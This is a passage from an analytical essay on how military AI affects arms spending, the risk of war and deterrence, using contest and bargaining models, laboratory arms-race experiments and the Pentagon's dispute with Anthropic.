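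Strong defence is still the best position, and they warn against reading the result as a case for offensive weapons. Governments have often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. The two states' average welfare also combines a winner with a loser that no longer exists, which makes it a strange measure of the war for the loser. A state that conquers one rival still needs an army if it has others.

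Nuclear weapons are another reason the U shape seems a poor guide to the United States and China. If both can retaliate with them, war may be so destructive that even a certain conventional victory isn't worth it. In that case, a change in the offence-defence balance doesn't make a deliberate war attractive, but it may still change how much each side spends and what it is willing to risk in smaller conflicts.

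Arms spending and the risk of war can move in opposite directions. If military AI makes attacks so effective that a larger army adds little protection, military budgets could fall while war becomes more likely.

### Allies and rivals react differently

Another country's arms purchases can be complements or substitutes for one's own, depending partly on whether that country is an ally or a rival. Hamada (1995), in *The Structure of Arms Races*, compares allies who share the protection each buys with neighbours who feel threatened by each other's weapons.

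Suppose two equal countries each have an income of 100 and would spend 10 on defence if the other spent nothing. In Hamada's model of an alliance, each benefits fully from the other's spending, so each relies partly on the other and spends only 5.3. If they are rivals, and each unit one buys cancels half a unit of the other's security, each spends 18.2. The difference comes only from their relationship, since their incomes and preferences are the same in both cases.

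Hamada argues that the end of the Cold War moved many countries from the first case towards the second because, without a common enemy, states no longer knew which neighbour might become a threat. This change was narrower than his title suggests. He notes that spending by the Western and Soviet blocs had already worked as complements during the Cold War, so the change was mainly among countries that had been on the same side.

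Hamada's evidence is also thin. He relies on earlier research showing that larger NATO members spent a larger share of their income on defence, and he leaves the reverse pattern among unallied countries to be tested. In his model, rivals always respond to more weapons with more weapons, whereas a rival in Tullock's contest eventually gives up. An analyst who uses Hamada's equation for two hostile states therefore assumes that their purchases will be complements.

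If the United States buys a military AI system, China might spend more in response, while an ally that expects to use the American system might spend less on systems of its own.

### Arms races in the laboratory

Economists have run controlled arms races with students. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for a game of 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". Rockets accumulated from round to round.

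A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all their past earnings and 90% of what they could earn from later rounds. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both. If the player with fewer rockets struck, only that player was ruined.

Striking never earned anyone money, so players who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of others, should not have struck or bought rockets. Most pairs did buy them, and many fought.

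| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half-rocket lead, with trade | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When players started equal and could see each other's rockets, 12 of the 29 pairs bought a rocket at every opportunity and stayed level. They behaved as though their purchases were complements. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and nine of those leaders struck immediately.

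A permanent half-rocket difference reduced spending by two-thirds but made strikes much more common. Some of the fall came from the strikes themselves, since players ruined early had little reason to buy more. But even the pairs that stayed peaceful spent only AU$3.17 per player. A large lead seemed safer than a small one. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one player led by at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket.

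Hiding the number of rockets made strikes rarer, probably because an attacker couldn't be sure of surviving. This is evidence against the idea that secrecy about military AI always makes conflict more likely. However, the players in that version had nothing to negotiate over, so secrecy could only make an attack riskier and couldn't cause the bargaining failures that Fearon described.

Trade gave the players a better reason to keep each other in the game, because they could share an extra AU$7 in each round if they agreed on how to divide it. The proportion of pairs in which a strike occurred fell from 70% to 27%, but spending on rockets did not fall.

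Abbink and colleagues' experiment tested fear more than greed, because a successful attacker captured nothing. Baliga and Sjöström have modelled how such fear spreads between states, which matters more in a crisis than in setting a budget. The experiment's game also guaranteed victory to any player with half a rocket more than the opponent, whereas real generals cannot be certain of winning. Its results are therefore better evidence that small, visible advantages can be dangerous than of how often states would attack.

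### What military budgets can and can't reveal

The obvious real-world test is whether American and Chinese spending on military AI rises together. The $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI-enabled command and control is a rough guide to American spending, but it leaves out much of the money for drones and other autonomous weapons. It may also include radios, computers and staff that the Pentagon would have paid for anyway. China publishes no comparable figure, and civilian companies develop much of the technology its armed forces use.

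Even an accurate record of both sides' budgets over time would be hard to interpret. Spending could rise on both sides because each was reacting to the other, because Taiwan had become more valuable to both, or because AI had become cheaper to adopt. The contest model also predicts higher spending when a weaker side catches up, which is very different from a leader trying to increase its advantage.

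Timing would help separate these explanations. If the United States announced an unexpected programme and China then changed its purchases of the weapons most affected by it, that would be fairly good evidence of a reaction, whereas a general rise in both defence budgets would not be. An analyst should also look at what the rival bought, since China might respond to American targeting software with decoys or more missile launchers and report no extra spending on AI.

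In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre argued that in most military revolutions, such as those involving tanks and aircraft, finding the best way to use a new technology mattered more than having it first. On this view, the United States and China are competing to adopt AI, and their AI budgets are a poor guide to who is ahead.

The best cyber models have held only a short lead, which supports his view. If a rival can get a similar model within months, a lasting advantage has to come from inputs that are harder to copy, such as data and trained people.

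But adoption is hard to separate from spending. Armies have to pay for training, secure computers and new equipment, and the earlier example with a price of 10 applies to those costs as much as to the software. In Ukraine, being able to make millions of drones has been important, as has knowing how to use them. A state that adopts AI well can also give its rival a reason to spend more on missiles or drones, which could start a spending race.

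Scharre worries about a race in speed. He recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how America should respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but faster ones. A state might hand more decisions to software because its rival had done so, even if its commanders would rather make those decisions themselves. This could happen without any rise in military spending, so an analyst looking for an AI arms race should also track how long each side gives people to approve an attack.

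## Counting who pays for war and who decides on it

The contest models treat each state as one person who bears all the losses from a war and takes the whole prize. In reality, soldiers, taxpayers and civilians bear most of the losses, while a few leaders decide whether to fight. Machines can therefore reduce the losses that leaders bear without reducing the country's total losses.

### Separating the costs

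| Cost | Who bears it | What military AI probably does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Taxpayers, often years later | Lowers the price of each attack, but may raise the total if armies attack more |
| Soldiers' lives | Soldiers and their families | Lowers it for the side with the machines and raises it for people who have to face them |
| Civilian lives | People near the fighting, or wherever the enemy retaliates | Could do either |
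| Political blame | Leaders | Lowers it if voters mainly count their own dead soldiers |

Blame is mostly the way leaders come to feel the other costs, so an analyst shouldn't add it to a country's total.

Suppose State A would lose the equivalent of 20 units in a war with B, made up of 6 in money, 10 in soldiers' lives and 4 in civilian lives. A's leader gives full weight to soldiers' deaths, because voters do, but only half weight to money and civilian deaths. A then replaces most of its soldiers with machines, which cost more money, and B responds by attacking A's cities.

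| | Cost to A, with soldiers | Felt by A's leader | Cost to A, with machines | Felt by A's leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Soldiers' lives | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian lives | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 20 | 11 |

The country loses as much as before, but the leader feels about a quarter less of that loss. A leader who didn't foresee the attacks on cities would expect to feel only 8.5.

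This narrows the bargaining range but doesn't cause a war by itself, since half the strip is worth 50 to the leader and fighting for it is worth only 39. But suppose a war would also bring the leader popularity worth 12. Fighting with soldiers would then be worth 47 to the leader, less than peace, but fighting with machines would be worth 51. The leader would therefore prefer a war with machines to a fair division that would leave the country much better off. Fearon set this case aside, but military AI may affect it more than any other.

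Legislatures can restrain such a leader if they have to approve the war. FPRI's *military robotics might enable conflict while reducing costs* (2019) notes that the US Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, and that sending troops into danger is politically damaging. A president may find it easier to go to war without Congress when no troops are in danger. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could keep bombing Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without Congress's approval, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. Most of the aircraft in that campaign had pilots, so the same argument would be easier to make for a war fought with machines.

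### When there are no soldiers to shoot at

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, likens an army to a factory that produces security from capital and labour. Rich countries have plenty of capital, but their people are expensive to lose, so they have spent decades buying tanks, artillery and aircraft to do what soldiers once did. This substitution was limited because combat still needed human judgment at the front. Remotely piloted aircraft let the person making those judgments sit somewhere safe, and software that makes some of the judgments itself takes the substitution further.

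Gartzke expects wars that put fewer soldiers at risk to be more frequent but less decisive. Governments learn during a war how much the other side is willing to lose, but a side that loses only machines reveals little about its willingness. The fighting then drags on because neither government has learned enough to settle.

Gartzke's most worrying prediction is that fighting with machines could put civilians in more danger. If one side fights with machines and a weaker side fights with people, the weaker side can destroy machines, but its opponent will replace them. To make the war painful, it has to kill people, and its opponent has hardly any on the battlefield. It must therefore give in or attack leaders, supply lines, allies and cities. Gartzke's precedent is Mogadishu, where a Somali warlord killed 18 Americans and so persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

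When both sides have machines, the winner has a similar reason to widen the war. A government whose machines have lost can still refuse to concede, as Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait during the bombing of 1991. The winner might then destroy the loser's factories to stop it building more machines. If the loser still refuses to concede, the winner has to consider hurting the loser's people.

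Gartzke had no war between machines to study, so he relied on reasoning, and he doesn't always predict more violence. A weaker side that expects to lose and won't attack civilians should make a deal. He thinks automation may bring peace to some places and fighting to others that powerful states used to ignore.

The war with Iran fits his prediction about the weaker side fairly well. Iran couldn't stop the bombing, so it attacked merchant ships. But it had threatened for decades to close the strait, and would probably have tried to against any air force. So far, Ukraine is evidence against the idea that machines will remove soldiers from the battlefield, because both armies use enormous numbers of drones and still need many soldiers.

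Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, also expect more wars, even optimistically assuming that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They argue that better weapons make the problem worse, since more capable machines can keep more soldiers out of danger. The deaths from additional wars could then outweigh the lives saved in each war.

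How likely military AI is to raise total war deaths depends on whose deaths we count. If machines cut an army's deaths in each war by 80%, its total deaths rise only if it fights more than five times as often, which seems unlikely. But if civilian deaths per war stay the same, any increase in the number of wars raises the civilian total.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. That would probably make leaders more careful, but a government would have to tell soldiers that it was exposing them to danger partly to make itself hesitate.

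### Moving troops and using them

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) is a doctoral dissertation that models major powers confronting each other over a third country. Although RAND published it in July 2026, it was submitted in August 2023, so the research predates the war with Iran and most of the recent progress in AI.

The dissertation identifies three ways autonomous weapons might make war more likely. They could improve a state's chance of winning, lower the economic cost of war, or increase the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

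The author recommends that the United States respond with technology that improves its chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising (getting forces ready and into place). The author finds that lowering the cost of the fighting itself is not the way to deter an attack. This is surprising, because a state that can fight at low cost ought to make more believable threats.

A simple game, which is not from the dissertation, shows one way this can happen. Suppose the third country is worth 40 to the United States. If the United States doesn't mobilise, a rival takes the country. If it does, the rival backs down three times in four and otherwise fights. In a war, the United States wins half the time and loses 15 from the fighting whether or not it wins, so war is worth 5 on average (20 − 15). The average value of mobilising, before subtracting the cost of mobilising, is therefore 31.25 (¾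 × 40 + ¼ × 5).

| | Value of mobilising | Cost of mobilising | Does the United States mobilise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 31.25 | 35 | No |
| Fighting costs 10 less | 33.75 | 35 | No |
| Mobilising costs 10 less | 31.25 | 25 | Yes |

The United States pays for mobilising whenever it mobilises, but pays for fighting only if the rival attacks anyway. The same saving therefore matters four times as much if it reduces the cost of mobilising rather than the cost of fighting.

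The answer changes if fighting is so costly that the United States wouldn't go through with it. If fighting costs 30, war is worth −10 even after the troops have arrived, and a rival who knows this will ignore them. Lowering the cost of fighting could then make the threat credible. The recommendation makes most sense for a state that would already be willing to fight once its forces were in place, and it's far from clear that this describes the United States in a war with China over Taiwan. Cheap mobilisation would also help a state that wanted to attack.

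### What the public thinks of robots

If leaders avoid war because voters hate casualties, replacing soldiers with robots should make voters more willing to support war. A dissertation tested Russian public opinion using a hypothetical scenario and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence.

This doesn't fit well with the prediction that machines make war politically easier, but several things could explain the mismatch. A survey that finds "no significant effect" may have been too small to detect one. If a survey puts 500 people in each of two groups and about half of each group supports the war, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a real effect of four points. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin falls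 to about three points.

People told that their army will use robots may not conclude that fewer soldiers will die. They may expect a longer war or think robots are unreliable. A better test would use four groups to vary the weapon and the expected deaths separately. If support rises when expected deaths fall, but not when robots replace soldiers and expected deaths stay the same, then people care about casualties and have no particular view of robots.

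Russia is also an unusual place to ask these questions. People there may be afraid to tell a stranger that they oppose a war, and a government that controls the news can hide many of its casualties. Soldiers' deaths may therefore cause Russian leaders less trouble to begin with, so replacing soldiers with robots may make less difference. I would not assume the result holds for American voters without a separate test.

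Keeping soldiers out of danger can also make it easier for leaders to stop a conflict from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, public demand for revenge would probably have been much stronger.

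### Buying from a company that can say no

A government that wants to use the best AI models in a war has to buy them from private companies. These companies have large civilian businesses, so they can survive turning down military work, unlike a shipyard that builds only warships. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much pressure each side can put on the other.

Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic was willing to sell to the military but rejected Hegseth's terms because it objected to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention. The supply-chain risk label that followed effectively stops defence contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the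 Pentagon hours later, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

The government relied on two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had acted illegally and had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one, so the exclusion remains in force for now. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since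 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons to use. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges also suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company could justify the label. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", but so is every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

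Seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, told the court in October that the ruling would let a government punish any contractor that fell out of favour. The Pentagon's own behaviour also makes the risk hard to believe, because it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. If the Pentagon had thought Claude was an urgent danger, it would probably not have wanted to keep using it, unless it couldn't do without it.

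Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company can demand better terms once an army has built its systems around that company's model, and a government can threaten to ban a company that has already invested in military work. Fear of either outcome can prevent a useful investment.

The dispute also shows that a company has limited power over how governments fight. Its terms restrict an army much less when a competitor will sell a similar model on looser terms. Hoping that AI companies will prevent particular military uses of AI therefore means relying on all the leading companies to refuse, or on a law.

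### Depending on one supplier

The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other companies by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was not a neutral source, but a switch within months suggests that models are easier to replace than most weapons.

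How much strength an army loses when it loses its AI supplier depends on what it gave up to buy the AI. In the earlier budget example, the price of AI fell to a quarter of its original level and A rearranged its forces. Suppose A then loses the AI and goes back to staff officers with maps and radios, so I returns to 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, A had bought more ships and missiles, and its strength falls from 1.8 to 1.1, still above its original 1. With an elasticity of 2, A had cut its conventional force by 60%, and its strength falls from 2.5 to 0.7.

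An army that has used AI to cut its numbers has therefore given its supplier much more power over it. Having several suppliers reduces this dependence, but it helps less if their failures are related. If each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a thousand. The failures may well be related, because different models can run in the same data centres, and whichever model Maven uses, the army still depends on Palantir for Maven itself.

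Replacing a model also doesn't fix the systems around it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The main problem was that the Pentagon's portal did not let users build AI agents or connect the model to their email.

### Who gains from the spending itself

Companies and military services can also push a country to spend more than its rivalry calls for. In the contest model, suppose the people who set A's budget get back a fifth of every unit spent, through jobs in their districts, promotions or campaign donations. A unit of weapons then costs them only 0.8, so they keep buying until the next unit adds only 0.8 to A's expected gain, instead of stopping when it adds 1.

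| Who gains from spending itself | A spends | B spends | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Those who set A's budget | 30.9 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| Those who set each budget | 31.3 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The last two columns leave out the private gains. When only A has this problem, its spending rises by almost a quarter and B's hardly changes. A loses little because it wins more often, and B bears most of the damage. When both have it, each country is a quarter worse off and its odds of winning are the same as before. Lobbying in both countries can therefore make their budgets rise together, even if neither government is reacting to the other.

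On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

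Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has. Creating the command requires a law, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate any powers already available. So the executive may partly build the command before Congress agrees to it.

There is a good case for the command, because the existing services have built careers and traditions around crewed ships and jets, and few senior officers have argued for cheap drones. But the memo also requires the services to set up career fields in robotics. In a few years many officers' promotions may depend on buying more robots, and the military could become biased toward robots instead.

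It is easier to show that companies and services have these interests than to measure how much they add to the budget. Congress's protection of the Air Force's old surveillance drone is fairly direct evidence that politics can sustain spending on equipment the military no longer wants. Such spending may even slow down AI by using up the money for it. Steckler notes that Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war. Luckey may be right, but he would also profit from selling the weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses contracts obtained through a lawsuit to show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These ties give companies a chance to influence what the Pentagon buys, but they don't show that the companies increased the overall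 budget.

Anthropic is a partial exception, since it risked a great deal of business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. But it objected to two uses of its model and was willing to sell it for many others.

The new command's first few budgets should provide better evidence. If its drones replace crewed aircraft and ships that would have done the same jobs, cost is enough to explain the purchases. If the Pentagon keeps buying both, and neither China's forces nor the value of what is in dispute has changed, the services and their suppliers are the more likely reason.

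## Judging whether AI-backed threats deter

A threat deters a rival that expects to do worse by attacking than by keeping what it has. If state A gets better software, that can change what its rival, B, expects from a war, but B also has to know about the software and believe that A would fight. An analyst can start with the bargaining range, the set of settlements both states prefer to war, and then add B's doubts about A's software and willingness to fight.

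A and B still dispute a strip worth 100, and each would win a war half the time. This time each would lose 15 by fighting instead of 20. War is then worth 35 to each of them (50 − 15), so any division that gives A between 35 and 65 is safe. More generally, A's share has to lie between

100p − a and 100p + b

where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the losses that A and B expect. The width of the range equals the two losses added together, so it is the cost of war that leaves room for peace.

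If machines replace soldiers on both sides and each side's loss from war falls to 5, war is worth 45 to each, and neither gains by fighting only if A already has between 45 and 55. If the border has long given A 60 and B 40, B used to do better by leaving it alone but now gains 5 by fighting. A could prevent the war by giving B another 5. But governments rarely give up land without a fight, and A's government may not notice that B now has a reason to attack.

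Disagreement about who would win narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 57.5% and B puts A's chance at 42.5%, a difference of 15 points. If each side expects to lose 15 points by fighting, A will settle for 42.5 and B will let it have as much as 57.5, so they can still agree. If each expects to lose only 5, A insists on 52.5 and B offers at most 47.5, so they can't. In this example, agreement is possible only if the difference between their estimates is no larger than their combined expected losses, which are 30 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The same mistake about strength is therefore more likely to prevent a settlement when both sides expect to lose less in a war.

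### Why the total effect has no fixed sign

AI can change each of Lindsay's four quantities (power, cost, demands and uncertainty) in ways that keep the 60–40 border safe or upset it. Each row of the table starts from even odds and losses of 15 and changes one thing.

| What AI changes | Safe range for A's share | Who has reason to fight at 60–40? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 to 65 | Nobody |
| A's chance rises to 70%, and both know it | 55 to 85 | Nobody |
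| A's chance falls to 30%, and both know it | 15 to 45 | B |
| Each side's loss falls to 5 | 45 to 55 | B |
| Each side's loss rises to 25 | 25 to 75 | Nobody |
| The strip becomes worth twice as much to both | 42.5 to 57.5 | B |
| Each side overrates its own chance by 7.5 points | 42.5 to 57.5 | B |
| Each side underrates its own chance by 7.5 points | 27.5 to 72.5 | Nobody |

When the strip doubles in value, losses of 15 are only 7.5% of its value, so the range narrows just as it would if fighting became safer.

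The answers also depend on where the border is. With a 70% chance of winning, A has no reason to attack if it already holds 60, but it would if it held only 50. An analyst must also judge the changes together. If A's chance rises to 70% and both losses fall to 5, the safe range becomes 65 to 75. A, which holds 60, then has reason to attack, although neither change alone would have given it one.

Lindsay adds that a government can't have the most strength, the lowest costs, the most influence and the greatest stability all at once. One that wants to change the status quo will probably have to accept more risk of war, and one that wants stability will have to give up some influence. A government can't learn from the model which of these to prefer.

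### When showing a weapon spoils it

In this example, the losses are still 5, the border is still at 60–40, and neither government will agree to move it. A has a secret cyber weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If B knew, it would expect only 35 from a war and would not attack, because it has 40 in peace. B doesn't know, so it expects 45 and attacks. A gets 55 on average from the war, which is less than the 60 it had in peace.

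A could reveal the weapon, but then B might repair the flaws it exploits. If B repairs them all, the odds are even again, B attacks and A gets only 45. If B can't repair any, A keeps its 60. Revealing the weapon is better than hiding it only if A thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B can't repair any of the flaws.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could have made the submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans lost much of the ability and needed years to recover some of it. Announcing such a weapon without proof does little to deter an enemy, since a state without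 one could make the same announcement.

Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and the rival would struggle to counter it. The alleged American programme Canopy Wing, which was meant to disrupt Soviet military command in the early 1980s, was worth hiding because it would have been hard to replace and easy to counter. In 1983, by contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted their radio messages. The disclosure contradicted Moscow's account of the incident and did the Americans little harm, because the method was hardly unique and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

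A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

### Which AI capabilities a state can show

A can easily show that it has many drones, and knowing how many doesn't enable B to shoot them down. A state can also show its targeting speed fairly easily after a war, as Washington did when it published its totals for Iran without explaining how the software worked. Better ways of finding submarines or hidden missile launchers seem much more like the secret of the 1960s, and a state that had them would probably keep quiet about them.

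Cyber weapons are the usual example of something a state can't reveal. Lindsay, drawing on his earlier work with Gartzke, argues that deterrence works poorly in cyberspace partly because these weapons depend on hidden flaws. AI may weaken this argument. A flaw that took experts months to find is hard to replace, but the model in the UK cyber tests found its way through a network quickly and cheaply. A state with such a model could reveal one way in and still expect to find others. This would show that it can find flaws, an ability the rival can't remove with a single repair. The demonstration would be most useful before the rival had a similar model to repair its own flaws.

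Software that advises commanders may be the hardest kind of military AI to show to a rival. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that secrecy and the opacity of AI models make it difficult to threaten rivals with them visibly. Even a model's developers struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer, so a rival who watches it do well in an exercise learns little about how it would perform in a war.

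Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, is more optimistic about autonomous weapons and recommends showing new ones in large exercises. He imagines a naval blockade in which autonomous weapons attack any ship that comes within a set distance. He thinks the blockade is most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows this. If the weapons are unreliable but the fleet believes they are reliable, the blockading side is bluffing successfully.

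An exercise can show that a weapon hits its target, but it can't easily show that the weapon will be in autonomous mode during a crisis, because an officer could change the setting without the other fleet noticing. In Sacks's blockade, the blockading side therefore needs some way to prove that people have given up control, which is much harder than proving that the weapons work.

### Whether cheap threats are believable

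A state may know exactly how strong its opponent is and still doubt that the opponent would fight. Lindsay argues that sending machines to fight adds to this doubt. A state might send them because they do the most damage or because it is unwilling to lose soldiers, and its opponent can't tell which.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks threats that require little sacrifice can be more believable than threats that require a lot. The traditional view is that a threat is convincing when it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't make. During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Germany mainly because their deaths in a Soviet invasion would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, argues that sending soldiers shows a willingness to start a fight but not to continue it, and that voters are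 more likely to tolerate a long campaign if only drones are at risk.

One example illustrates both arguments. Suppose A's voters will accept total losses of 12 before they force the government to stop fighting. If A fights with soldiers, it loses 4 a month and can continue for three months. If it fights with machines, it loses 1 a month and can continue for a year. If B can hold out for six months, only the campaign with machines can make it give in, as Zegart expects. But B can't observe the voters' limit. If A's preference for machines convinces B that the limit is only 3, B will expect the campaign with machines to end after three months too. B could also increase A's losses by attacking ships or cities, which A can't replace with machines.

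Zegart's *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2018) surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed. According to Stanford, the officers were studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, and Zegart's argument concerns the use of advanced drones against a state that has none. The officers knew far more about war than most survey respondents, but none of them was deciding whether to give in to a real threat.

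The condition that only one side has drones is very important. At the 60–40 border with losses of 15, A would rather give up as much as 25 than fight. If drones cut A's loss to 5 while B's stays at 15, A will give up no more than 15, so its threat to defend the border becomes more believable. B still expects 35 from a war, less than the 40 it already holds, and has no reason to attack. Once B has similar machines and its loss also falls to 5, it expects 45 and has a reason to attack. Few of America's likely opponents still lack armed drones. The war with Iran was a poor test of Zegart's argument, both for this reason and because the United States relied heavily on expensive missiles.

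### How much a signal has to cost

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, agree with Zegart that cheap threats can work, but they still expect states to need signals that cost something. They apply Fearon's models of signalling to a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that doesn't. Both states are rational, and the target doesn't know how much the challenger values the issue or what a war would cost it. The challenger is willing to fight if

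pv − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value it puts on the issue and c is its cost of war. Sterbenz and Trager argue that when autonomous weapons lower c, the challenger can prove its resolve with a less expensive signal.

Suppose, for example, that p is one half and c is 20. Then only a challenger that values the issue at more than 40 will fight. One that values it at 39 won't fight, but it would spend nearly 39 on a bluff that was sure to work. A signal therefore has to cost about 40 to rule out bluffing. If c falls to 5, every challenger that values the issue above 10 will fight, so a signal that costs 10 is enough.

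The same change gives the challenger reason to fight over issues it values at between 10 and 40, which it used to leave alone. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states to make more threats over minor matters.

Strong states may also have trouble finding a suitable signal of resolve. Moving drones to the border might be so easy that a bluffer would do it too, while sending a brigade would seem far out of proportion to the issue. A private demand is often convincing because it risks provoking the other side, but a very strong state risks little by provoking a weak one. Sterbenz and Trager think such states will rely more on their reputations, which can also cause wars because a government that has staked its reputation on a demand finds it hard to compromise.

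Their result changes if B can do serious damage to A's homeland, such as by bombarding its cities. In that case c stays near 20 however cheap A's drones are, and a convincing signal still has to cost about 40. Between the United States and China, which can strike each other's cities, cheap deployments of machines would therefore be very weak evidence of resolve. Sterbenz and Trager expect that putting soldiers in danger will become a stronger signal as fewer states do it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) provides some support, because players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, so drones would be a poor replacement for the troops in Germany.

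### Using software to make a commitment

Automation could also make a threat more believable by making it harder to back down. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea with nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. Respondents read different versions of the warning, including vague threats, explicit nuclear threats and threats to launch through an automated system.

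Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. Automating the threat seemed to help further, but the evidence was inconsistent across the three studies. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not a reason to build such systems. The experiment probably overstates how useful automation would be, because respondents read that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it.

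*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state use laws or algorithms to commit itself to how it will signal, while staying free to decide whether to fight. Before a dispute arises, the defender adopts a rule that ties a visible and costly action, such as putting forces on alert, to how resolved it later turns out to be.

In one of their examples, with the values multiplied by 100, the prize is worth 300 to a resolved defender and 80 to an unresolved one. Forty percent of possible attackers would stay away if they were sure the defender would fight. An unresolved defender would therefore gain 32 (40% of 80) by passing as resolved, so a resolved one has to spend 32 to set itself apart. If a rule determines the action, an unresolved defender can't imitate a resolved one, so spending 10, the smallest visible amount, is enough.

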